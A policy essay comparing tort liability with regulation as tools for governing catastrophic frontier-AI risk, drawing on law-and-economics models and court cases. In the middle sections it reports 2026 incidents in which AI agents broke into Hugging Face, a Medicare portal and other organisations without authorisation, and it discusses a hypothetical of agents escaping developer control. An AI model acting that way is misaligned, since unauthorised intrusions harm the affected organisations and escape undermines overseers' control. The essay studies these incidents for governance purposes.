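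The catastrophe that creates the bill could also wipe out the valuation, because customers might leave and governments might ban the product or shut down the whole industry. Even ordinary trading moves the valuation a great deal. Although nothing had gone wrong with its models, Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to just over $97 at the close (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Across all shares outstanding, that fall removed roughly $190 billion in market value, more than all the cash and short-term investments the company had reported for September.

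The losses could spread to other developers. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so a catastrophe caused by Anthropic would also reduce Google's wealth. A catastrophe that ended public tolerance of advanced AI would hurt every company in the business. Developers would therefore have the least money when courts were trying to collect damages from them.

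### How owners limit their losses

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. An opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or something else will deal with the harm a company does to outsiders. The article argues that this assumption fails for existential harm, which no fund can compensate, and that companies should therefore need a licence before they sell shares. A supporter of liability could agree that existential harm cannot be compensated but reply that most harms are smaller, and that the amount of money behind the company matters for those.

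Owners can limit the money available to pay for an accident by placing dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. An accident then bankrupts the subsidiary and leaves the parent untouched. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes how shipping and oil companies reacted when the American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would reduce shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to take on refiners' liability by owning their oil until it arrived, for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel.

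Some shipowners prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. These two figures can't show how much of the change the law caused, because Congress passed it only near the end of those eleven years. The companies' announcements are better evidence of their motives.

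Research on other hazardous industries supports the same conclusion. Van ’t Veld and colleagues mention statistical studies which found that significantly more small firms entered these industries after liability increased. Trout considers the evidence from environmental liability strong, and cites *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, a 1990 paper by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins.

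The economist T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that poor firms might still take enough care, or even too much. If an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, a dollar it spent on care is a dollar the victims would otherwise have taken, so care effectively costs the firm less. But van ’t Veld and colleagues answer that a firm run for its shareholders would pay out its spare dollars as dividends rather than leave them for victims, so each dollar spent on care would cost the owners a full dollar. The dispute hardly matters for catastrophes, because with a 1-in-25,000 chance of an accident, the discount on a dollar of care is 0.004 cents.

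AI developers would find it harder than tanker owners to split into small companies, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of capital. They might still let a separate company run a risky product, or rent computers instead of owning them. Courts can sometimes respond by "piercing the corporate veil", which means making shareholders, including a parent company, pay for what the corporation did. Shavell thought this would reduce risk to the extent that shareholders had their own assets at stake and could control the corporation. A parent company can usually control its subsidiary, but Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a special share. Making Google pay as a shareholder would therefore provide more money for victims, but Google would still have little control over Anthropic.

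The prospect of a government rescue can make a developer less careful in a similar way, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". Suppose the developer in the $10 trillion example sees a 50% chance that the state would pay any damages for it and leave its $500 billion untouched. Its enforceable liability falls to $125 billion, it spends $94 million on care, and the chance of catastrophe doubles to 1 in 12,500. But if the government compensates victims and lets the company fail, the owners lose as much as they would without a rescue, so they have no reason to be less careful.

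### Do rich developers have enough to lose?

Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He judged it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon would be judgment-proof (unable to pay damages) at that level. He thought several start-ups plausibly would be, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He considered Anthropic, then valued at around $60 billion, the start-up most likely to escape insolvency by raising more capital. Anthropic now has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay such a bill without selling shares.

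This led Trout to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the main problem with frontier developers' incentives, which surprised him because he and Weil had both argued the opposite. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and supports compulsory insurance, so his conclusion is more credible for weakening one argument for it. But he chose $20 billion for his test because that is about the most insurers could cover. A million deaths would cost 500 times as much, so a company could pass the test easily and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

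Trout's second argument doesn't depend on the size of the damages. In the usual model, a firm cares only about its current assets and ignores its future profits. But a rich developer stands to lose future profits too, and has more of them to lose than a small one. van ’t Veld and colleagues include future profits in their model. Shareholders in it pay for an accident out of their own pockets as long as the firm is worth more than the damages, so the firm's market value, rather than its cash, limits its liability. The researchers assume, however, that accidents leave the business itself unharmed, as a chemical spill might. An AI catastrophe could destroy the business. Shareholders would then refuse to pay, but they would also have lost their investment whether or not anyone sued.

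That loss can give a company a strong reason to be careful. If a catastrophe were certain to wipe out a $1.1 trillion company, then under the formula from the $10 trillion example, the company would spend $116 million and face a 1-in-110,000 chance of disaster. That is much safer than 1 in 25,000, though the risk is still nine times the ideal. A company's wealth can therefore reduce the risk even when it could never compensate the victims, and a law that pushed dangerous work from rich companies to poor ones could increase it.

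Some developers also have reasons to be careful besides protecting their share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Shavell's model leaves out such commitments, though it is hard to know how well they would hold up under commercial pressure.

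Future profits can also encourage haste. Trout thinks that for many start-ups the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind competitors, while a lawsuit over a rare catastrophe seems remote. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He offers no data for this intuition about two people, but if he is right, giving developers more money to lose would change their behaviour less than Shavell's model predicts.

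## Could victims trace the harm and sue?

A developer rich enough to pay for an accident still pays nothing if no victim wins a lawsuit. In Shavell's formula for enforceable liability, q·min(h, y), q is the chance of a successful suit. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) lists the main reasons q falls below 100%. Victims may be unable to find the injurer or prove that the injurer caused the harm, may miss the legal deadline, or may decide that the claim is too small to pursue. The paper calls an injurer who escapes in any of these ways a "disappearing defendant".

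### But-for cause and proximate cause

American courts apply two tests of causation. Under one, the but-for test, a victim must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. For example, if a quarry firm forgets to sound its warning siren and a rock smashes a greenhouse, the missing siren is not a but-for cause, because no warning could have saved the greenhouse.

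Proximate cause concerns how closely the harm is connected to the danger that made the conduct careless. If a villager hears no siren and a rock breaks his arm, the firm is liable for the arm. If he then loses his savings to a swindler he meets in the hospital waiting room, the firm is probably not liable for that loss, even though it would not have happened without the accident.

Sometimes a defendant's carelessness leads to harm only through another person's crime. Courts once tended to treat that crime as ending the defendant's responsibility. Most now hold the defendant liable if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that doesn't put locks on its guests' doors can be liable to a guest who is burgled.

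### A weapon built with a model's help

If a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to build a weapon that kills a thousand people, the developer will argue that the attacker could have found the same advice elsewhere. Suppose experts agree that such attackers succeed 2% of the time without the model and 3% with it. One in three successful attacks would then not have happened without the model. But a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true. If these statistics are the only evidence, the families lose every case, and the developer pays nothing for the extra attacks. A claim might still succeed if chat records show that the attacker was stuck until the model corrected his mistake.

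The legal scholar David Rosenberg argued in 1984 for proportional liability when causation is hard to prove. Under that rule, each family in the example would collect a third of its damages, and the developer's average payment would equal the harm its model had added.

The families would also have to show that the developer was liable despite the terrorist's crime. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a company that they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because it considered the bombing unforeseeable. AI developers would find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, since they test their models for this kind of misuse before release. In a negligence case, though, the same tests could help a developer argue that it took reasonable care.

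Judges may soon have to answer these questions. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had helped users plan mass shootings. The allegations were still unproven.

### An agent that acts without instructions

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can do damage that no human intended. The victim then has no criminal to blame, and the company may say it could not have predicted what the agent would do. A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A company can still argue that it was careful, or that something else caused the harm.

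Before victims can sue, they have to learn that a break-in happened and whose agent was responsible. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face also investigated on its own, using an open AI model to review more than 17,000 actions (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

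By late July, Hugging Face knew whose agents had attacked it, but it chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing power for research on defences, a sum that was not an estimate of his company's losses. He told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He also described his negotiations with OpenAI as good. A private settlement reached under threat of a lawsuit can encourage care much as a court award does, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

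On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the attack. LASST acknowledged that no AI agent had attacked it (Playtech.ro, *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*). It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs can use only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to a problem, and LASST says the attack diverted its work and resources. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

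LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to computers, so a win would not make OpenAI pay for the harm at Hugging Face. Nor would a win in the broader suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Those nonprofits also claim that they had to divert resources, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. Both suits seek to control future conduct, which makes them closer to regulation than to a suit for damages.

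OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest of these tests.

An Australian case took almost as long to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff there noticed the email the next day, 84 days after the breach, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

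OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI apologised to Australians, and the government began considering whether the company had broken the law. OpenAI's review found that the agent had not accessed patient records, so it is unclear what compensation any patient could have claimed.

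Nobody can calculate q from these cases, because they exclude incidents that no one discovered. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It told Australians that it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A victim could hardly afford such a search, and would need OpenAI's records to attempt it.

This gives developers considerable control over how likely they are to be sued. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* noted that disclosing such incidents was still voluntary in Australia. A company that expects to pay for any harm it discovers has a reason to stop looking for it. The Australian government plans to require immediate reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. Such a rule could make lawsuits more effective as well as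 inform regulators.

### Many systems and one market crash

Suppose ten firms use AI agents to trade shares, and all ten agents sell at once. Sales by any six would have been enough to crash the market, so each firm can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its sales. A court that applied the but-for test literally would therefore find that none of the ten caused the crash.

Courts make an exception when, for example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, would extend this reasoning to groups such as the six sellers. Investors would still have to prove that each firm was careless, which would be hard because selling shares in a falling market is usually reasonable.

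Victims would also need to establish what happened. When American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators first focused on one large automated sale. Five years later, prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash.

Even clear proof might not be enough, because courts generally don't allow negligence claims against strangers for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury to the plaintiff's body or property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost income during a long gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts worry that without a limit, everyone who lost business because of an accident could sue the company responsible. But the limit also allows a company to cause a huge financial loss and owe very little. Courts still allow claims for deaths and physical damage, so the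 rule matters less for a pandemic than for a market crash.

### When everyone loses thirty dollars

If 100 million people lose $30 each, they lose $3 billion in total, but none of them has a good reason to sue alone, because even the filing fee in a federal court is several hundred dollars. In *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), Richard Posner, by then a federal judge, wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". He was explaining why courts allow class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. When the claims are combined into a $3 billion case, a lawyer can afford to spend millions of dollars on it.

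A class action works best when one event harmed everybody in the same way. A judge may refuse to allow one if each person's case depends on different facts, such as what a chatbot told them and whether they believed it. Companies can also require customers to give up class actions and take disputes to private arbitration. The US Supreme Court upheld such a contract in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Bystanders haven't signed these contracts, so they can still sue as a class, but that won't help them if none of them has a valid legal claim.

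State attorneys general can sue even if no victim is willing to. Florida's attorney general relied on the power to enforce consumer law in the public interest in a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed young users. Geo News reported that they want damages, civil penalties and the profits OpenAI made from those users. The sums can be large. Meta had already agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

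Attorneys general have limited staff, however, and choose their cases partly for political reasons. Penalties for breaking consumer law also don't have to match the harm. The eight states also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. Courts disagree about how broadly this theory applies. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million public nuisance award that the state had won against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson.

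Like the nonprofits, the states want to control what AI companies do next. Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Market-share liability addresses cases where victims know what kind of product harmed them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over harm from DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many firms had made the drug to the same formula, and the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers according to each firm's share of the market.

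The method suits AI badly because models differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a developer with weak safeguards has 10% of users but causes half the harm. If courts divided damages by number of users, that developer would pay a tenth and its more careful rivals would pay the rest. Courts have mostly refused to extend the method to other products, often because those products varied too much.

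### Delay and open-weight models

Long delays weaken a case even when only one company could be responsible. If an AI agent writes software with a hidden flaw, years may pass before the flaw causes an accident, and by then the developer may have deleted its records or gone bankrupt. Many time limits for suing start when the victim discovers the injury, but some start when the company sells the product and can expire before anybody is hurt.

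Legislatures can relax these requirements. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe the Superfund law, which the US Congress passed in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste. It makes owners and operators of contaminated sites liable without proof that they caused the contamination, and it created a fund for sites where no one can identify a responsible party. The European Union's directive on environmental damage, by contrast, requires a causal link to an identifiable polluter.

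Harm from an open-weight AI model can be harder to trace than pollution from a waste site, which stays in one place. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that make it work, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it privately. The developer then has no record of what a particular user did. If a criminal deletes his copy, victims may never learn which model he used. If they do, the developer can blame the criminal and whoever removed the safeguards. The victims' best argument may be that publishing the model was itself careless, because the developer could expect people to remove its safeguards. Even if they won, enforcing the judgment may be difficult if the developer is in another country.

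### Why escaping suit differs from running out of money

In Shavell's formula, a firm that escapes half of all lawsuits takes as much care as one that can pay for only half the harm. The quarry firm expects to pay $500,000 per $1 million accident if it can pay in full but is sued only half the time, or if it is always sued but owns only $500,000. In both cases it spends $5,000 on care, when it should spend $10,000.

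Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this equivalence depends on what care does. It holds if care makes accidents less likely without changing their size, and if spending on care doesn't reduce the assets available to victims. Some care instead limits the damage once an accident happens. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, and an AI developer might spend money on ways to shut down runaway agents quickly.

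In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents have a 1% chance of escaping its control, whatever the developer does. The table lists the developer's options, with amounts in millions of dollars. The last two columns add the developer's spending on care to the damages it expects to pay.

| Spending on care | Harm if agents escape | Care plus expected harm | Cost to a rich developer sued half the time | Cost to a developer always sued that owns $500 million |
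|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 500 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 320 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 200 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Society would be best off if the developer spent $2 million. The rich developer that escapes half its lawsuits spends $1 million, because every dollar of harm it prevents still saves it 50 cents on average. The developer with $500 million spends nothing. Its first million dollars of care reduces the harm from $1 billion to $500 million, but it would lose everything it owns either way.

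This second developer could pay all the damages if it took proper care, since the harm would then be only $320 million. It still prefers to take none. Using x* for the right spending on care, h(x*) for the harm that remains and p for the chance of an accident, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that the developer will take proper care only if its assets are at least:

h(x*) + x*/p

In the example, this is $320 million plus $200 million, or $520 million. A developer that owned $550 million would therefore spend the full $2 million if victims always sued. If it escaped half the suits, it would again spend nothing, because taking no care would cost it $2.75 million on average and proper care would cost $3.6 million. A small change in either its assets or its chance of being sued can therefore make a large difference to safety.

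Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also challenge the idea that negligence works better than strict liability when some injurers are not sued. Suppose the quarry firm is rich, and villagers sue after half its accidents. Proper care costs the firm $10,000. If it spends only $5,000, it has a 2% chance of an accident, and its total expected cost is $15,000 if it must pay whenever it loses a suit. It therefore chooses proper care.

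However, the but-for test lets the firm avoid paying for accidents that would have happened anyway. Proper care would still leave a 1.2% chance of an accident, so carelessness adds only 0.8 percentage points. The firm's expected damages are half of $8,000, or $4,000, while care costs $5,000. It saves $1,000 by being careless, so negligence produces no more care than strict liability would. If the villagers had only these statistics as evidence, the firm would pay nothing, because its carelessness would account for 40% of the accidents, which is too few to meet the more-likely-than-not standard.

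## Who can best judge how much safety is enough?

Liability is weaker for the largest harms because an AI developer has limited assets and may escape suit. Shavell's other two conditions, private knowledge and administrative cost, usually favour liability over regulation. In frontier AI, the knowledge advantage is smaller because developers themselves understand the worst risks poorly, and the cost advantage is smaller because there are so few developers to inspect.

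### The case for leaving the judgment to developers

Weil told Filan that most of the relevant expertise is in the leading AI companies, and that he doesn't think Congress knows better than they do. He added that even the companies don't yet know how to build safe systems. A regulator has to estimate how large the risk is and work out what to do about it. Under strict liability, the company decides whether to run more tests, add safeguards or wait six months for better tools.

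Weil also argues that rules can spread established precautions but give companies little reason to look for new ones. In an invented example, a developer's system creates $100 million of expected harm. A $10 million research project has a 30% chance of finding a safeguard that halves that harm and costs nothing to use. A strictly liable developer funds the project because it expects to save $15 million in liability. A developer that only has to follow a rule would save nothing, and neither would one that already meets the court's standard under negligence. But if the strictly liable developer expects to pay for only half the harm, its expected saving falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the project costs, so it doesn't fund the project either.

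Other companies could copy the safeguard. If five developers each created $100 million of expected harm, the research would be worth $75 million to society, but no single company would spend more than $15 million on it. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits can't solve this problem and suggests prizes and other subsidies for safety research.

A regulator could help by passing findings from one company to another. The policy researcher Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that companies that share findings directly risk breaking antitrust law. They need a go-between, which could be a government agency or a private body.

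### Outdated rules and captured agencies

Lawmakers often decide which AI models to regulate by setting a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Ball argues that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. A fixed threshold also covers more companies, including smaller ones, as the technology spreads. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, including their research practices and internal use of AI. Such a law would go out of date more slowly, but someone would still have to update its requirements.

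Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency, but also notes that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit lawsuits. A captured agency can also weaken liability, because courts treat compliance with its rules as evidence of reasonable care.

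Courts can adapt to new technology by judging each case on its own facts, but they do so slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a court rules on them. Weil accepts that litigation may be too slow, so he wants legislatures to announce strict liability early, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. His plan relies on lawmakers whose technical judgment he doubts, but writing a law that makes companies pay for harm takes much less technical knowledge than writing one that lists the right precautions.

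### What developers miss or avoid learning

Under liability, each developer decides whether to release a system based on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose five rivals have built similar systems. Releasing one would earn $1 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Four developers estimate the risk correctly and don't release their systems. The fifth puts the chance at 0.2%, expects to pay $400 million, and releases its system.

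Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and pays too much. Trout finds both overconfidence and the winner's curse in the AI industry, which is young and has many venture-backed start-ups. A safety standard would bind the fifth developer whatever it believed. Weil conceded to Filan that liability alone would do less to restrain a company whose leaders dismiss the danger. He would add compulsory insurance so that a more cautious insurer also had to judge the risk.

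A developer can also gain by not investigating its system's risks, as Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Records of internal tests can help victims prove that the system caused their injuries. The records can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages.

Liability can give a developer a reason not to test its system. Suppose an untested system has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, and victims without internal records win 20% of their suits. The developer expects to pay $20 million. If it tests the system and fixes some of the problems, the chance of damage falls to 4%, but the test records help victims win 80% of their suits. The developer now expects to pay $32 million, although the expected harm has fallen from $100 million to $40 million. Under a negligence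 rule, the same records might instead help the developer prove that it was careful, so liability can either discourage or encourage testing.

In 2024, van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested strict liability as a possible solution, but one of them, Ramakrishnan, now thinks it could make the problem worse. A company that publishes a model's weights has no logs that could link the model to an attack, so victims may struggle to sue. Under negligence, a court can hold the riskier choice of publishing against the developer. Strict liability removes that disincentive to publish, because the court no longer asks whether the choice was reasonable.

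Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against companies that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after some catastrophes. He doubts that these changes would be enough. A regulator can order tests and demand the results, even if the company fears they could be used against it in court.

Judges and juries also need experts to explain the evidence, and those experts often have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan observes that former AI company employees founded many of the leading independent testing groups and make up most of their staff. He supposes that many of these people still have a financial stake in their former employers. A government agency would have to recruit from much the same pool.

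Weil told Filan that juries can make large errors without ruining incentives, as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction. But this works only if companies can pay the high awards. Suppose the right award is $400 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $700 billion. The average award would be right, but a company with $500 billion would pay an average of only $300 billion.

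### Who found out first in 2025 and 2026?

Developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, because they have it before anyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No agency could have learned this on its own without access to the model.

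Public institutes have nevertheless found things that developers missed. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI then fixed them. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report that Ramakrishnan cites as evidence of rapid capability gains in areas critical to safety.

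Developers have been much slower to notice what their own systems did. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim disclosed it, and that case prompted Anthropic to look for its models' earlier intrusions. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a similar delay at Google, which revealed only later that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May. According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour.

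These cases support Weil's claim that developers hold most of the evidence, but they also show that a company can leave evidence unexamined for months. They don't show that fear of lawsuits caused the delays, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that could help people sue them.

Lawsuits can reveal information that a company has not volunteered. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, and the allegation remains unproven. A court may establish what happened, but a regulator that had required a testing record could have checked that record before the model was released.

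*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to check companies' safety claims. It calls for developers to document how they manage risks. Such records could also help courts, which the paper says already use voluntary AI standards to judge what is reasonable practice.

### What each system costs to run

Liability usually saves the cost of inspecting harmless firms, but that saving is small when only a handful of companies need inspecting. Ball thinks government can oversee so few frontier developers without massively expanding its own capacity.

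A regulatory agency that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. Inspectors' salaries therefore matter less than whether their work reduces the risk and how much it delays useful systems.

Weil expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as liability does for the same reduction in risk, because officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage systems that benefit people who don't pay for them. For example, a system might earn its developer $2 billion, bring outsiders $5 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $4 billion overall, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would cancel the project.

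Weil would subsidise a system's benefits to outsiders and still hold the developer liable for the harm. The subsidies would save the project if officials could tell which systems deserved them, so his plan also requires officials to make difficult judgments about technology. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because a court can weigh a system's benefits to outsiders when deciding whether its release was reasonable.

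### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues want to rely mainly on regulation. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and as a supplement afterwards, since the threat of lawsuits can push companies to do more than the rules require. Weil instead wants to rely mainly on liability, with other policies filling its gaps.

Van der Merwe and colleagues disagree with Weil most sharply about harms larger than a company can pay for. They would use regulation to address these harms. Weil would rely on punitive damages after smaller accidents, but he accepts that this would fail if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first.

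Weil concedes several other limits in his reply and in *The limits of liability*:

| Problem | Why liability struggles | What Weil suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions that prevent only small accidents | Companies may reduce their bills without reducing the risk of catastrophe | Possibly other policies |
| Developers abroad | Courts may be unable to collect, and strict laws may drive development elsewhere | Treaties to enforce foreign judgments |
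| AI run by governments | Governments are often immune, and officials respond more to politics than to damages | AI designed to obey the law |
| Theft by foreign states | A company may be unable to stop the theft even if it would be liable | Security rules and government help |
| Election interference | Victims usually have no legal claim | Other policies |
| Open models that help rivals catch up and speed up a race | The link to any later harm is too remote for a lawsuit | Possibly direct regulation of open models |

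Regulators would face some of the same problems, especially with developers abroad and AI run by governments. But these concessions leave Weil relying on regulation or diplomacy in many of the situations people fear most. Liability is most likely to work against a private company whose assets the courts can reach and whose systems fail on a small scale before they fail on a large one.

The two sides also disagree about what courts can judge. Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's view that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a system. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. If he is right, a jury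 could decide whether a system was too dangerous to release, as a licensing agency would, but only after somebody had been hurt.

Ramakrishnan's view has changed with the technology. In September 2024, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, he thought they were emerging and that lawsuits could not remain the main safeguard. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give officials or independent private firms the power to check that they do.

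### Licensed private evaluators

A market for private regulators might combine public authority with private expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements, while industry bodies that write standards don't answer to voters. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company the proposal could regulate. They had outlined the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

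Under their plan, a government decides the result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete to find better methods. One that oversees banks might build software to sample and audit the banks' transactions automatically. The government audits the regulators and sets rules to protect their integrity, since companies would otherwise have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

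The plan works best when the government can measure results, which is hard to do for catastrophes. If one private regulator allowed a one-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe and another allowed one in 10,000, their chances of going 20 years without a catastrophe would be 98% and 99.8%. The government would have to judge them by more frequent events, such as break-ins by AI agents, without knowing how closely those events tracked the risk of catastrophe.

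A regulator would also need to know who was building and using advanced systems. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and autonomous agents. A register of agents might also help victims find out whose agent harmed them.

Ball would make private oversight voluntary. A developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would receive protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. The government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, also promotes independent verification organisations and links them to developers' duty of care.

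Ball's bargain gives developers a reason to accept inspection, but it removes some of the pressure to do more than the inspectors ask. If a terrorist built a weapon with a certified model's help, the victims' families could lose their claim against the developer even if a better safeguard would have stopped him. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such conditional liability shields could lock in current safety practices while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. Hadfield and Clark's plan does not depend on shielding developers from liability, so a legislature could require private oversight and preserve victims' right to sue.

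## Can punitive damages price harms that no court could compensate?

Courts can already use punitive damages to make up for the times when an injurer escapes liability. If only one in four of a quarry firm's $1 million accidents leads to payment, the court should charge the firm $4 million for each one that does. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this rule the "multiplier principle". In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

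The multiplier can't help with the largest AI risks. After extinction no one could sue, so there would be no award to multiply. After a million deaths the ordinary damages would already exceed everything the developer owns, so multiplying them would not make it pay more.

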